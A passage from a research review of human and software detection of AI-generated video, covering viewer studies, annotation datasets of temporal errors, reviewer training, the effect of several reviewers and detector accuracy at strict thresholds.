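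The starting picture is part of the explanation. In the test by Shykula and colleagues, the closed models worked from a written prompt alone, while the open models made some clips from a prompt and others from the first frame of a real clip. Viewers caught 47.1% of the open models' text-to-video clips and 35.1% of their image-to-video clips. In the crisis test, by contrast, every model started from a real first frame.

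The starting picture can't account for the whole gap, because closed models are still easier to spot among text-to-video clips alone (64.9% against 47.1%). A starting picture also doesn't make every model's clips harder to spot. HunyuanVideo's image-to-video clips were spotted slightly more often than its text-to-video ones, though the difference could be due to chance. Sarfraz and colleagues found image-to-video clips much easier to spot, but they used a different model for each method.

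The prompts may have put the closed models at a disadvantage. Shykula and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 write one description of each real clip from four still frames, then gave that description to every generator. One of their example prompts includes bright, even lighting typical of a television studio. If a model follows such an instruction too literally or adds extra polish, the result may look too perfect. This could explain why the highly rated Grok Imagine and Wan 2.6 did poorly, but nobody asked the viewers what gave those clips away.

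A forger can also adjust the prompt and try again, as Leotta and colleagues did when they built their collection. They adapted the prompts to each model and inspected every clip for anatomical errors, faulty rendering and problems over time. They then changed the prompt or settings for rejected clips and regenerated them until they passed. A test that uses a model's first attempt will therefore tend to overstate how well reviewers would do against someone who discards the failures, because easily seen temporal inconsistencies would be among the first flaws removed.

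The clips also differed in data rate and length. In the talking-person test, the open models' clips had about a quarter to a third as much data per second as the real clips, while most closed models' clips were closer to the real ones. Heavy compression can blur the details that reveal a fake. Veo 3.1's clips lasted only four seconds, so viewers had less to examine than with the other generators.

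Content rules affected both comparisons. The platform that Shykula and colleagues used for the closed models restricted clips of official statements, so those models made only the other two types of scene. In the crisis test, safety filters blocked some requests to Seedance 2.0, which supplied clips for only 1,524 of the 1,830 real scenes. If the blocked scenes were the violent and chaotic ones, the remaining clips may have been easier to make convincing, which would partly explain the low hit rate for Seedance 2.0.

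No one has tested these explanations directly. Researchers could settle much of the question by giving open and closed models the same starting pictures for both types of scene, then showing all the clips to the same viewers.

### Whether human detection is declining

The best evidence about change over time comes from audio. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) compares a 2021 test of fake speech with a larger one from 2026. Listeners caught about the same share of fakes in both, 72.9% in 2021 and 71.2% in 2026, but the share of real recordings they accepted fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. The paper concludes that people have become more suspicious of all recordings, not worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech.

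The second half of that conclusion is sound, but the first half doesn't follow. If people became more suspicious but could still tell fakes from real recordings equally well, they should flag more real recordings and catch more fakes. Their ability to tell the two apart, measured by d-prime, was about 1.21 in 2021. With that ability and the 2026 false-alarm rate, listeners would have caught about 80% of the fakes. They caught 71%, and d-prime fell to about 0.92. The simplest explanation is that fakes became harder to hear, and extra suspicion hid this in the hit rate.

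The two tests used different listeners, and the 2026 test covered a much wider range of speech systems, so some of the drop could come from the selection of fakes. Still, the example shows how a newsroom that tracks only the share of fakes its reviewers catch could miss a real decline, which would show up in the genuine footage they wrongly reject.

*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) describes a 2025 study of still images by Högemann and colleagues, in which people were substantially worse at recognising AI-made scenes from more advanced models.

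No published study seems to have repeated the same kind of test on video years apart, as has been done for speech. The closest evidence is the gap between fully generated clips and older kinds of fake in the test by Shykula and colleagues. Together with the results for speech and pictures, that gap makes a decline in detection likely. The decline is uneven, though, as viewers still caught three quarters of the clips from two recent closed models but did no better than guessing on clips the open model LTX 2.3 generated from a real picture.

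Reviewers therefore can't use a model's age or reputation to judge how hard its clips will be to recognise, and they usually don't know which model made a clip. The type of scene is a more useful guide. A short, silent clip of one person talking gives a viewer few clues, especially if it could have been generated from a real photograph. Finding nothing wrong with such a clip is much weaker evidence that it is real than finding nothing wrong with a long shot of a crowd.

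The decline could mean that generators make fewer temporal inconsistencies, or that they make cleaner pictures while the errors over time remain. In the second case, reviewers who carefully compare different moments in a clip would gain an advantage over those who look for waxy skin or mangled hands. Neither test can show which explanation is right, because viewers only said whether each clip was real. The hidden-object tests of late 2026 used Wan 3.0 and Seedance 2.5, the successors of models in these two tests, and there seem to be no published figures yet for how often people recognise their clips as AI-generated.

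## Studies that ask people to mark what is wrong and when

Annotation studies ask people to point out each error in a video and often to say when it happens. They show which errors people noticed, including temporal inconsistencies, but they do not measure how well people tell generated video from real video, as real-or-generated tests do. Most of the annotators worked only on generated clips, so their marks show what people can find when nearly every clip contains an error.

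### How annotators mark a clip

In the most detailed version of the method, an annotator steps through a clip frame by frame, draws a box that follows the error, and records the error's type, its start and end times, and a short explanation.

In *Learning Human-Perceived Fakeness in AI-Generated Videos via Multimodal LLMs*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this method to build DeeptraceReward, a collection of 4,334 marks on 3,318 generated clips. They call their annotators experts but don't say how many there were or what they were expert in. Because the work was slow, the annotators explained only 62.7% of their marks and gave detailed categories for 60.9%.

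When annotators couldn't decide between two types of error, such as whether an object had merged with another or disappeared, they looked at the case together and took a majority vote. One or two more people then reviewed each clip. These steps probably removed careless marks, but they also mean nobody knows how often two annotators working alone would have marked the same thing.

The clips came from 2024 text-to-video models, and about half of the marks are on clips from one of them, Pika 1.5. Fu and colleagues discarded clips that were badly degraded or incoherent throughout. They also kept only clips in which something moves, because people sometimes couldn't tell that a nearly still clip was generated. On the project's website, *DeeptraceReward*, they call this bias toward movement deliberate, since errors are much more likely in scenes with movement. Even after this selection, there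 were some clips (6.0%) that the annotators couldn't identify as AI-generated or not.

About 90% of the marks that have a category fall into one of nine. Objects may distort, blur suddenly, follow an unnatural path, merge, split or disappear. An extra object may appear, an object that should be still may move by itself (a beer glass slides along a table, for example), or the background may warp.

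### When an error starts

Fu and colleagues used the marks to train AI models to find errors in the same way. They concluded that the easiest task was telling whether a clip was real or generated, followed by explaining the error, drawing a box round it, and finally saying when it began, which was the hardest. They scored timing by the gap between the model's start time and the annotator's, as a percentage of the clip's length, so zero is a perfect score.

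The evidence for this ranking is weaker than it looks. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no training on the marks, all scored exactly 100. A model giving real answers would get that score only if it placed every error at the opposite end of the clip from where it occurred. A version of the team's model that never learned to give start times also scored 100, so this is probably the score for a missing or unusable answer.

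The best trained model's timing was off by 21.9% of the clip's length, or about a second and a quarter in a typical 5.7-second clip. The centre of its box was off by 13.6% of the largest possible distance, so by this comparison timing was somewhat harder than location.

Even being off by 21.9% may reflect little skill. The average mark lasts 4.0 seconds in a 5.7-second clip, so on average, errors start no later than 1.7 seconds in, about 30% of the way through. A program that always answered "from the beginning" would therefore be off by no more than about 30% on average.

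Fu and colleagues don't explain why timing is difficult, but two reasons are likely. Their best model saw only two frames per second, so it could easily miss the moment when something changed. Many errors also have no clear starting point. A coat that slowly changes shade is wrong by the end of the clip, but careful people could disagree about when it became wrong.

Hondru, Hogea and colleagues (2025) found in *ExDDV* that people disagree about timing. Their collection consists mostly of face swaps and similar edits to real faces, so the errors differ from those in fully generated video. Two paid annotators clicked on errors as each clip played, and software recorded the time and place of every click. They could also play the original video alongside the fake. Both marked the same 100 clips, and the table shows how many of their clicks matched.

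| How close two clicks must be | Match in time | Match in place | Match in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 second, 50 pixels | 54.7% | 79.6% | 35.1% |
| About 2 seconds, 75 pixels | 66.1% | 89.7% | 53.8% |
| About 4 seconds, 100 pixels | 84.5% | 93.9% | 75.9% |

Some of the matches in time must be luck. The average clip lasts 17.5 seconds and has 4.9 clicks, so if one annotator clicked at random, about 45% of the other's clicks would still fall within a second of one of those clicks. The exact figure depends on how Hondru and colleagues paired the clicks, but the observed 54.7% is not far above it. The matches in place also overstate how well annotators agree, because nearly all the errors in a face swap are on one face.

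The disagreement may matter less than it looks from the figures. If a mouth flickers for ten seconds, two annotators can click five seconds apart and still be marking the same error. A reviewer's report that the mouth flickers is therefore more reliable than the time they give for it.

### Agreement about the type of error

Annotators agree more when they only have to say what is wrong. For *GenVideoLens* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026), seven graduate students with a background in AI each judged 400 generated clips of one to five seconds. After training, they answered yes, no or not applicable to 15 questions about each clip, such as whether the textures looked natural, whether movement was continuous and whether events happened in a logical order. They didn't draw boxes or record times.

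Zou and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The students' kappa was 0.68, where 0 means that annotators agreed no more often than chance would predict and 1 means that they always agreed. Their final answers were about 65% yes, 23% no and 12% not applicable. If individual students answered in similar proportions, chance agreement would be about 49%, and a kappa of 0.68 would mean that two students gave the same answer about 84% of the time.

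Some of that agreement was easy to reach, because one question asked whether text in the clip was readable and 340 of the 400 clips had no text. If the kappa includes these answers, it overstates how well the students agreed on difficult questions. Zou and colleagues also report one kappa for all 15 questions, so it's unclear whether the students agreed less about temporal inconsistencies than about texture.

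When the students split four to three, two experts who could see the earlier answers decided. In *TriDF* (Jiang-Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a collection of fakes of people, at least three of more than 50 annotators judged each item, and the majority answer became the label. Voting like this gives every clip a clear label, but people using the labels can't tell a unanimous decision from a close one. TriDF's annotators also saw the real and fake versions together, which probably made it easier to agree.

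### How many errors people mark

For *GeneVA*, Kang, Silva and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers on Prolific, who earned $10 an hour, mark 16,356 clips from three generators. To cover more clips, they had only one person mark each, so the data can't show how well workers agreed. The workers watched a three-minute tutorial and had to play each clip to the end before marking it. In a pilot, people had often disagreed about what counted as an error, so Kang and colleagues limited workers to five marks per clip and told them to choose the most noticeable errors.

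The number of marks per clip varies widely between collections. Besides the two already described, the table includes *DAVID-XR1* (Ding, Su and colleagues, 2025), whose collection is called DAVID-X, and *BrokenVideos* (Lin, Peng and colleagues, 2025). In both, annotators click on a faulty area and the software SAM 2 traces its outline.

| Study | Generated clips | What annotators marked | Marks per clip |
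|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 16,356 | the most noticeable errors, up to five | 1.0 |
| Fu and colleagues | 3,318 | errors found frame by frame | 1.3 |
| Lin and colleagues | 3,254 | outlines of faulty areas | 1 or 2 in 80% of clips |
| Ding and colleagues | 416 | every flaw, with its type, frames and a point | 3.8 |

The crowd workers made far fewer marks than their limit of five. For OpenAI's Sora, the best of the three generators in that study, they averaged 0.87 marks per clip, so at least 13% of its clips had no marks.

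The collections differ in too many ways for the table to show which generators make the most errors. The DAVID-X clips run from under two seconds to 20 seconds and come from 15 generators, some much older and cruder than others. One flaw can also have more than one label, which raises the count. The instructions probably account for some of the difference in counts too, since people asked to list every flaw will look longer than people asked to name the most obvious ones.

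Seeing a clip's prompt may also affect how many errors annotators mark. The crowd workers could see the written prompts, and they marked about 1.5 errors per clip when the clip didn't match its prompt, compared with 0.8 to 1.0 when it did. Generators may make more errors when they fail to follow a prompt, but disappointed viewers may also be more critical.

### The share of marked errors that are temporal

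Only two of these collections include counts that allow an estimate of the share of temporal inconsistencies, and the two estimates differ widely. In DAVID-X, the most common label is object inconsistency, meaning that an object's shape, size, colour or detail changes between frames. It accounts for 888 of 1,562 labels, or 57%. Flickering or drifting textures account for another 19%, implausible movement for 5% and errors that appear as the camera moves for 1%. Together these four make up 82% of the labels. The true share of temporal inconsistencies is probably lower, because object inconsistency also includes distortion and lost detail that a viewer could see in a paused frame.

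About a quarter of the failures in GenVideoLens are temporal. Five of its 15 questions concern what happens over time: flicker, continuity of movement, the order of events, physical interactions and real-world logic. These questions account for 274 of the 1,364 published failures, or 20%, but the published counts probably contain a mistake. They show 362 of the 400 clips failing on natural composition, while no other question has more than 202 failures. If the yes and no columns are swapped for that question, the temporal share rises to 26%. The most common problems were small local faults such as smearing, which affected about half the clips, and unnatural texture, which affected 46%.

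Differences in how the researchers chose clips and categories could explain most of the gap. Zou and colleagues started with about 11,000 clips and kept those that looked realistic and visually coherent, which would have removed many of the worst temporal inconsistencies. Ding and colleagues wanted clips that varied widely in quality, and most of their six categories describe changes over time. So neither figure estimates how often generators produce temporal inconsistencies.

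The other collections are even less suited to the question. Nearly all nine DeeptraceReward categories describe changes over time, because Fu and colleagues selected clips for movement and built the categories around it. In BrokenVideos, temporal inconsistencies fall into at least three of the five categories, so counting the clips in each category wouldn't reveal the temporal share. A character who suddenly becomes someone else is a "semantic" error, a leg that bends backwards in mid-stride is a "technical" one, and clothing that changes colour is a "consistency" error.

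Kang and colleagues trained a program to find the areas that crowd workers had marked, which gives a hint about the errors the workers notice. On a scale where guessing scores about 1%, the program scored 13.2% when it was given five neighbouring frames and 10.3% when it was given only one, so most of what it could find was visible in a still frame. But the test covered only about 100 clips, and the five frames spanned half a second, which is too short to show a slow drift or an object that fails to return.

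Brison, Daiboo and colleagues (2025), in *FakeParts*, took a different approach and asked viewers for their reasons. Eighty people (60, according to the paper's appendix) each watched 20 clips, some of them real. After calling a clip real or fake, they typed a short explanation. Brison and colleagues found four common reasons for calling a clip fake:

- changes over time, such as jitter, unnatural transitions or overly smooth motion
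- odd faces and bodies
- blurry textures or mismatched lighting
- objects that behave unrealistically or break the laws of physics

Temporal inconsistencies come first in the list of reasons people gave, but the list doesn't show how often they gave each one. The fakes also differed from the real clips in ways unrelated to errors, such as frame rate. The real clips ran at 28 frames per second on average, while the clips with removed objects ran at six and those with AI-made in-between frames at seven. Viewers who complained of jitter may have been describing the low frame rate. People also wrote their reasons after deciding, so those reasons may not be what first made them suspicious.

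### What it would cost to mark an hour of footage

None of the studies that used boxes or outlines reports how long participants spent on each clip. The best published figure comes from Brison and colleagues, whose participants took no more than ten minutes to judge 20 clips and explain each answer, an average of at most 30 seconds per clip. Most clips in the collection last at least five seconds.

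If a reviewer spends t seconds on a clip that lasts L seconds, an hour of footage takes t / L hours to review. With t = 30 and L = 5, that's six hours, or $60 at the $10 an hour that Kang and colleagues paid. The $60 covers one person's verdict on each clip and a brief reason, but no boxes or times to mark the errors.

Careful marking would take much longer. The first two rows of the table use the published time, and the other three use assumed times for illustration.

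| Task | Hours of work per hour of footage | Cost at $10 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and short reason, one person | 6 | $60 |
| Verdict and short reason, three people | 18 | $180 |
| One second on every frame, at 24 frames per second | 24 | $240 |
| Five minutes per clip for boxes, times and explanations, one person | 60 | $600 |
| Five minutes per clip for boxes, times and explanations, three people | 180 | $1,800 |

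These costs would be several times higher with specialists, who earn much more than crowd workers. The estimate also assumes that reviewers can treat an hour of footage as 720 separate five-second clips. Someone who does that will miss a character who returns after ten minutes with a different face. Comparing every clip with every other would mean 258,840 pairs, so a reviewer would have to keep a list of the people and objects in the video and check each one when it reappears. None of these studies measured the extra time that takes.

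### False alarms and missed errors

Most of these collections have no false-alarm rate because their annotators saw only generated clips and so could not wrongly flag a real one. Several include real clips, but mainly to train or test software. GenVideoLens, for example, has 400 generated clips and 100 real ones, but its seven student annotators answered questions only about the generated ones. Ding and colleagues did have annotators mark real clips, but for the cues that showed the clips were authentic.

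Some of the marks may therefore describe things that also happen in real footage. Cameras lose focus, compression smears textures, and a fast-moving hand can seem to merge with the object behind it. An annotator who knows that the clip is generated has good reason to mark these as errors. If the DeeptraceReward annotators would have marked an average of, say, 0.3 errors per real clip, up to a quarter of their 1.3 marks per generated clip could describe effects that also occur in real footage.

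The viewers in the FakeParts study did see real clips and called 24.2% of them fake, which gives some idea of the risk of false alarms. They correctly identified 76.6% of fully generated clips as fake and 70.0% of real clips with partial edits. Brison and colleagues say in their abstract that partial edits reduce human accuracy by over 30%, but their own table shows a drop of less than seven percentage points. The viewers presumably gave reasons for their false alarms too. If Brison and colleagues had reported those reasons separately, reviewers would know which apparent errors are most often false alarms.

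Conversely, a clip without marks may still contain errors. Lin and colleagues trained software on 748 "clean" clips, which they labelled as having no faults, but people can only confirm that they found none. Some temporal inconsistencies are also hard to mark. If three balls roll into a tunnel and four come out, an annotator can draw a box round the extra ball, but if only two come out, there is nothing to box.

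Comparing independent annotators shows roughly how much people miss. If two people search the same clips separately, the share of the first person's marks that the second also made estimates the share of all errors that the second person finds. For the two annotators studied by Hondru and colleagues, that share is between 35% and 76%, depending on how close two clicks must be to count as a match. The estimate could be too low, because clicks on the same long-lasting error at different times may not match, or too high, because both people will find the most obvious errors.

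Software seems to miss errors in the same way. Ding and colleagues asked six AI models, including their own, to list the flaws in a set of test clips, then checked the answers by hand. The most thorough model, GPT-4.1, found only 43% of the genuine flaws that the six models found together.

The errors in these collections also come mostly from models of 2024 or earlier, such as the first Sora and Kling 1.0. Newer generators may make fewer errors, or different ones. Reviewers can still use the categories as a checklist, but the proportions are a poor guide to which errors a clip from late 2026 is likely to contain.

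## Whether time, training, more reviewers or software helps

An organisation that vets video can let reviewers rewatch clips, train them, assign more of them to each clip, or buy detection software. Researchers have tested all four, but they nearly always measured how often people or programs correctly identified fake clips, so there is little direct evidence on how well either notices temporal inconsistencies.

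### Watching again and watching slowly

In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026), 110 participants judged 40 clips, half of them fake, and learned after each answer whether the clip was real. They then judged the same 40 clips again in a new order. Someone who remembered all the correct answers would have scored 100%, but average accuracy rose only from 63.3% to 68.0%. With 40 clips from a second collection, it rose from 59.5% to 68.2%.

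| Collection | Round | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeAVCeleb | First | 51.1% | 24.5% | 0.72 |
| FakeAVCeleb | Second | 61.2% | 25.2% | 0.95 |
| DFDC | First | 46.6% | 27.6% | 0.51 |
| DFDC | Second | 61.4% | 25.1% | 0.96 |

These error rates can separate better discrimination from a greater readiness to answer "fake", although Hashmi and colleagues write that they can't. Readiness alone would also have raised the false-alarm rate, which barely changed. But people may have improved only because they remembered some of the answers. Their accuracy would have risen by the same amount if they had remembered the answers for 13% of the clips in the first collection and 21% in the second, and judged the rest exactly as before.

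People also changed 18% of their correct answers to wrong ones in the first collection, and 20% in the second. Nobody watched twice without feedback, so the benefit of simply watching again could be smaller than these figures or even zero. Everyone started the DFDC clips after finishing the others and receiving at least 40 corrections, yet their starting score was lower than on the first collection. The DFDC clips may be harder, but there is no sign that the corrections taught a skill that carried over to new videos.

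The fakes were older face and voice manipulations, and some had only altered sound, so a second look at the picture could reveal nothing.

Many newer tests let every viewer replay the clips, so they can't show what replay adds. People may not use it much, either. Viewers in the test by Shykula and colleagues could replay each five-second clip, but the median correct answer came 6.5 seconds after the clip first started, and the median wrong answer after 8.7 seconds. Two full viewings take ten seconds, so more than half of the answers came before a second one could have finished. Wrong answers probably took longer because the clips were harder, not because extra thought does harm. The two eye-tracking studies described earlier can't show what a second viewing adds either, because different people took part in each.

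Slow motion should make some temporal inconsistencies easier to notice and others harder. A ball that disappears on impact does so within a frame or two, and a reviewer can catch it by stepping through the frames. A coat that changes shade over five seconds would take 20 seconds to change at quarter speed, and the laboratory studies found slow changes the hardest to see. Speeding the clip up makes more sense for that kind of error. In the cartoon experiments, viewers were more than three times as likely to report a colour change that took one second as one that took 16, so playing a long shot at 16 times its normal speed might expose a slow drift. This is an inference from simple drawn scenes in which almost nothing else moved.

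### What training teaches

Half an hour of teaching can improve people's judgements of still pictures. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), an expert showed intelligence analysts seven real and 50 AI-generated images and pointed out patterns in them. The analysts' accuracy rose by nine percentage points, from 72% to about 81%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 to 15.4 points, so the true gain could be small. Every analyst took a test before and after the lesson, and practice may account for part of the improvement.

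The content of training matters more than how elaborate it is. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) compared several formats and found that short, plain descriptions of telltale signs worked best when accompanied by examples. Interactive features added nothing in the short term. Ten practice trials with feedback didn't help, and neither did an explanation of how the generators work. In earlier research it cites, feedback on 128 images improved people's judgements of AI-made faces, but only to chance level.

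Watching a generator at work may be more useful than reading about it. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment with faces made by StyleGAN, an older image generator. One group learned about visual flaws, another saw how the system produces a face, and a third did both. All three became more accurate than an untrained group, and more confident.

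Some of the benefit of training seems to last. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) concludes that a training video with practice tasks still helped people five months later. Of the 524 people in the main study, 342 took part in the follow-up, and they may have been the more interested ones. About 90% of participants said that the training had improved their ability, but this is weak evidence because people can overestimate how well they judge. In Hashmi and colleagues' study, participants' confidence in their judgements was about 12 points higher than their accuracy.

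All of these lessons used still images. Photographs can teach people to look for flaws visible in a paused video, such as garbled lettering or odd skin, but not to check whether the balls that leave a tunnel are the ones that went in. Training for temporal inconsistencies would have to teach a routine, such as listing the objects in a shot and checking each one after it has been out of sight. The studies of unexpected changes in photographs suggest that this would help, because people who were searching for a change did far better than people who weren't. The routine might also stay useful longer than lessons about particular visual flaws, which newer generators can remove, though generators are also getting better at keeping objects consistent.

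### Whether AI specialists do better

In the test by Liu and colleagues, the 13 AI specialists, who were graduate students and industry researchers, got 52.1% of their answers right, compared with 55.0% for the undergraduates. The specialists made only 286 judgements, so their true accuracy on these clips could be anywhere from about 46% to 58%. They could therefore be slightly more accurate than the undergraduates, but not much more.

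They did worst on a set of four clips, three of them real videos that a model had continued and one untouched. The specialists got 29% of these right and the undergraduates 40%, and no specialist picked out all three fakes and nothing else. On another set, which contained one relit video and two untouched ones, five of the 13 specialists (38%) got everything right, compared with a quarter of the undergraduates. The samples for both sets are tiny.

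Knowing how video models remove noise doesn't tell the people who build them where a falling ball ought to be, which fits the finding that lessons about how generators work didn't help. Knowledge of what a video shows may help more. Football experts notice changes in football scenes that novices miss, and a firefighter might similarly notice smoke that behaves impossibly. None of the comparisons of specialists and students tested that kind of expertise.

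### Five reviewers who make the same mistake

If one reviewer misses a fake a third of the time, it is tempting to think that five reviewers will almost never all miss it. That would be true if their mistakes were independent, meaning that one person's error said nothing about whether the next person would make it too. If each reviewer has probability p of calling a generated clip real, the chance that n independent reviewers all do so is

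pⁿ

In the crisis-footage test, students called generated clips real 33.9% of the time. If their errors were independent, five students would all call the same clip real in about 0.45% of cases (0.339⁵), or about 72 of the 16,038 generated clips. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* reports that this happened with 633 clips, or 3.9%.

Some of the gap arises because some generators fool students much more often than others, which raises the expected number of clips that fool everyone even if students' errors are independent. Clips from Seedance 2.0 fooled students 51.9% of the time, and clips from OmniWeaving 19.5%. With independent errors, about 3.8% of the Seedance clips (0.519⁵) and 0.03% of the OmniWeaving clips (0.195⁵) would fool all five students. The middle row of this table is the sum of the expected numbers for each generator.

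| Generated clips that everyone called real | Three reviewers | Five reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected, with one error rate for all generators | 625 | 72 |
| Expected, with a separate rate for each generator | 776 | 141 |
| Actual | 1,080 | 633 |

Differences between generators explain about a third of the excess for three reviewers and about an eighth for five. Most of the rest must come from differences between clips from the same generator. Some clips have no visible error, or one where nobody looks, and these fool most viewers.

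A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that 12 of every 100 clips fool each reviewer 80% of the time, and the other 88 fool each reviewer 28% of the time. The average is still about 34%, but about four clips in 100 now fool all five reviewers, and nearly all of those are among the 12 harder clips.

The figure of 633 may exaggerate how much people's mistakes coincide. Students gave only the first three verdicts on each clip. Two other people then judged all 1,080 clips that had fooled three students, and they called 84% and 67% of them real. If both were unusually trusting, they would have called more clips real than two typical reviewers. This is quite possible, because the students differed greatly in how readily they called clips generated. The comparison for three reviewers doesn't depend on those two people, and it shows a smaller but still clear excess of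 shared mistakes.

If the figures are taken at face value, five reviewers let through 3.9% of the generated clips, the same share as three independent reviewers would have. Extra reviewers therefore still help, but each one adds less than they would if reviewers' errors were independent.

The benefit of adding reviewers also depends on the rule for combining their answers. Under the strictest rule, a clip fails if any reviewer calls it generated or is uncertain. A single student would have failed 66% of generated clips and 28% of real ones, while three students together would have failed 93% of generated clips. If their doubts were independent, three students would also have failed about 63% of real clips. The true figure is probably lower, since people presumably tend to agree about which real clips look strange.

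If students' errors are independent, a majority vote among three of them mainly reduces false alarms on real footage and catches few additional fakes. The vote would correctly flag 65% of generated clips, compared with 60% for one student, and wrongly flag 13% of real clips, compared with 23%.

Voting can also discard the best evidence a group has. If one reviewer in five finds the inconsistency in the tunnel clip by counting the balls, the other four outvote them, even though a demonstrated temporal inconsistency in an unbroken shot is much better evidence than four impressions that the clip looks fine. A group that shares its evidence can act on that one observation. Forums such as r/RealOrAI, the Reddit community that *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* studies, may have this advantage because people there work on a question together.

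### Sharing marks on the video

Software can help reviewers share what they find. *Collab* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser plugin that lets people draw a rectangle on a playing video and hold it for as long as the suspicious part lasts. They add a label, a confidence rating and, if they like, a reason. The plugin merges marks that overlap enough in both place and time, and gives more weight to confident marks and reliable users. It measures overlap as the volume two marks share divided by the total volume they cover, with time as the third dimension. Later viewers see coloured areas on the video and can open the details.

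In a seven-day trial with 90 people, the full version of Collab reached 88.1% accuracy, and a version that didn't merge the marks reached 79.7%. Zhang and colleagues call that difference significant in their introduction, which would mean that merging marks helps. Their abstract instead reports the gain in accuracy over a version that didn't show people one another's marks, which would mean that seeing other people's marks helps.

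These are overall accuracies for deepfake videos, so they don't show whether people caught more fakes or mislabeled fewer real clips as fake. They also don't show how many marks concerned temporal inconsistencies. But the approach suits such errors well, because a mark can include a time range that directs later viewers to the moment when an extra ball appears.

Zhang and colleagues say that people should make their first marks before they see anyone else's, so that the marks stay independent, yet the plugin shows other people's marked areas by default. It hides their written reasons until the user asks for them, which should reduce the pressure to agree. But a viewer who sees a coloured box around someone's hand will look at the hand, and may never check the background. If the early marks are wrong, everyone who follows may repeat the mistake.

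### How detectors do on the clips that people judged

Software is much better than people at detecting older fakes. Detectors have scored between 87.5% and 97.5% on the same FakeAVCeleb clips that participants in Hashmi and colleagues' study judged with 63.3% accuracy in their first round. Software does much worse in tests on newer generated video.

Shykula and colleagues ran nine detectors on the clips of people talking from their human test. Researchers often summarise a detector's performance as its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen generated clip a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%. All nine detectors were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. Their AUCs were between 76% and 94% on the face-swap collection CelebDF++, but between 44% and 70% on the newly generated clips.

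AUC equals accuracy on a two-clip test, so people's answers can go on the same scale as the detectors' scores. The table's column for people shows their d-prime on each generator, converted to AUC with the bell-curve formula for pairs of clips. The "middle" detector is the one that ranked fifth of the nine on each generator.

| Generator | People | Middle detector | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
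| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 84% | 36% | 67% |
| Wan 2.6 | 84% | 64% | 88% |
| Kling 3.0 | 74% | 60% | 72% |
| Veo 3.1 | 68% | 40% | 77% |
| Wan 2.2, from a real picture | 58% | 63% | 88% |
| LTX 2.3, from a real picture | 51% | 72% | 84% |

Viewers flagged LTX 2.3's clips no more often than real ones, but all nine detectors did better than guessing on them. So software can find traces in these clips that people can't see. People found Grok Imagine's clips fairly easy to spot, but eight of the nine detectors scored below 50% on them, meaning they tended to rate a generated clip as more genuine than a real one.

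The best detector depends on which model made the clip, and reviewers usually don't know that, so they can't simply pick the best one. The detector GenD-PE had the best average, but another detector beat it on three of these six generators.

Retraining a detector on newer material sometimes helps. Shykula and colleagues retrained the detector GenD-PE on official-statement clips from a single open generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, and tested it on other kinds of scene. Its AUC rose from 66.5% to 96.8% on Grok Imagine and from 76.6% to 95.6% on Veo 3.1, though it had trained on neither. On the LTX clips made from real pictures, its AUC fell from 86.5% to 67.0%. Retraining on Wan 2.2 left the average almost unchanged, and retraining on LTX 2.3 lowered it. A detector update can therefore make a newsroom worse at catching the clips that its staff can't recognise.

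### Detectors that must rarely accuse real footage

AUC measures how well a detector ranks fake clips above real ones, but a newsroom or platform needs a threshold, usually one that rarely flags genuine footage. Liu and colleagues set 18 detectors to flag 1% of real clips and measured the share of fakes each one caught. The best, WaveRep, caught 14.1%. D3, which had the highest AUC of the 18 (69.3%), caught 1.3%, barely more than the 1% expected by chance.

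People would do no better under the same constraint. The viewers in that study had a d-prime of about 0.3, so the bell-curve formula predicts that they would catch about 2% of the fakes if they flagged only 1% of real clips. At its ordinary setting, D3 caught 73.9% of fakes and wrongly flagged 43.9% of real clips, which gives it a d-prime of about 0.8. It therefore separated the clips better than people did, although people judged only 22 of the 10,000 clips.

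The software and the people failed on partly different videos. Camera faults in real footage raised D3's false-alarm rate by 39 percentage points. They hardly made the undergraduates more suspicious, so a person who checks the clips a detector flags might clear many of the real ones with such faults. But both the viewers and the strongest detectors failed on real videos that a model had continued.

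Seven detectors in the same test are built on AI models that process images and text, and five of them can explain their answers in words. Most of the seven labeled nearly every video real. The two strongest also missed more fakes when the scene was a war, a crime, a disaster or surveillance footage, where a fake can do the most harm.

The results for crisis footage on RA-Bench are similar. Seven conventional detectors had AUCs of 67.6% to 98.6% in earlier tests, but on RA-Bench their average AUC for each generator fell to between 43.9% and 57.3%. The strongest general AI model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a balanced accuracy of 63.4%. The students reached about 66%, even if every "uncertain" answer counts as a mistake. On Seedance 2.0 videos, Gemini scored 54% and the students 56%. On LTX videos, Gemini scored 75% and the students 68%.

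Detectors can also succeed for reasons unrelated to the picture. The better of two versions of Skyra, a detector that explains its verdicts and points to specific moments, had a balanced accuracy of 74.5% on the 633 clips that had fooled all five people. When the researchers replaced the times attached to the frames with plain frame numbers, its score dropped to 53.7%. The times probably revealed how long a clip was or how its frames were spaced. Real clips in RA-Bench could last up to 15 seconds, while the generators' target length never exceeded eight. A student who noticed that long clips were always real could have used the same shortcut.

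Generated video is even harder to detect after people repost it. In a simulation of clips passing through social media, the three specially trained models in the RA-Bench tests went from catching nearly half of generated clips to almost none. Liu and colleagues found that repeated reposting also reduced WaveRep, their best detector at the strict threshold, to near chance, while D3's performance hardly changed. Reviewers should therefore run detectors on the earliest available copy of a clip.

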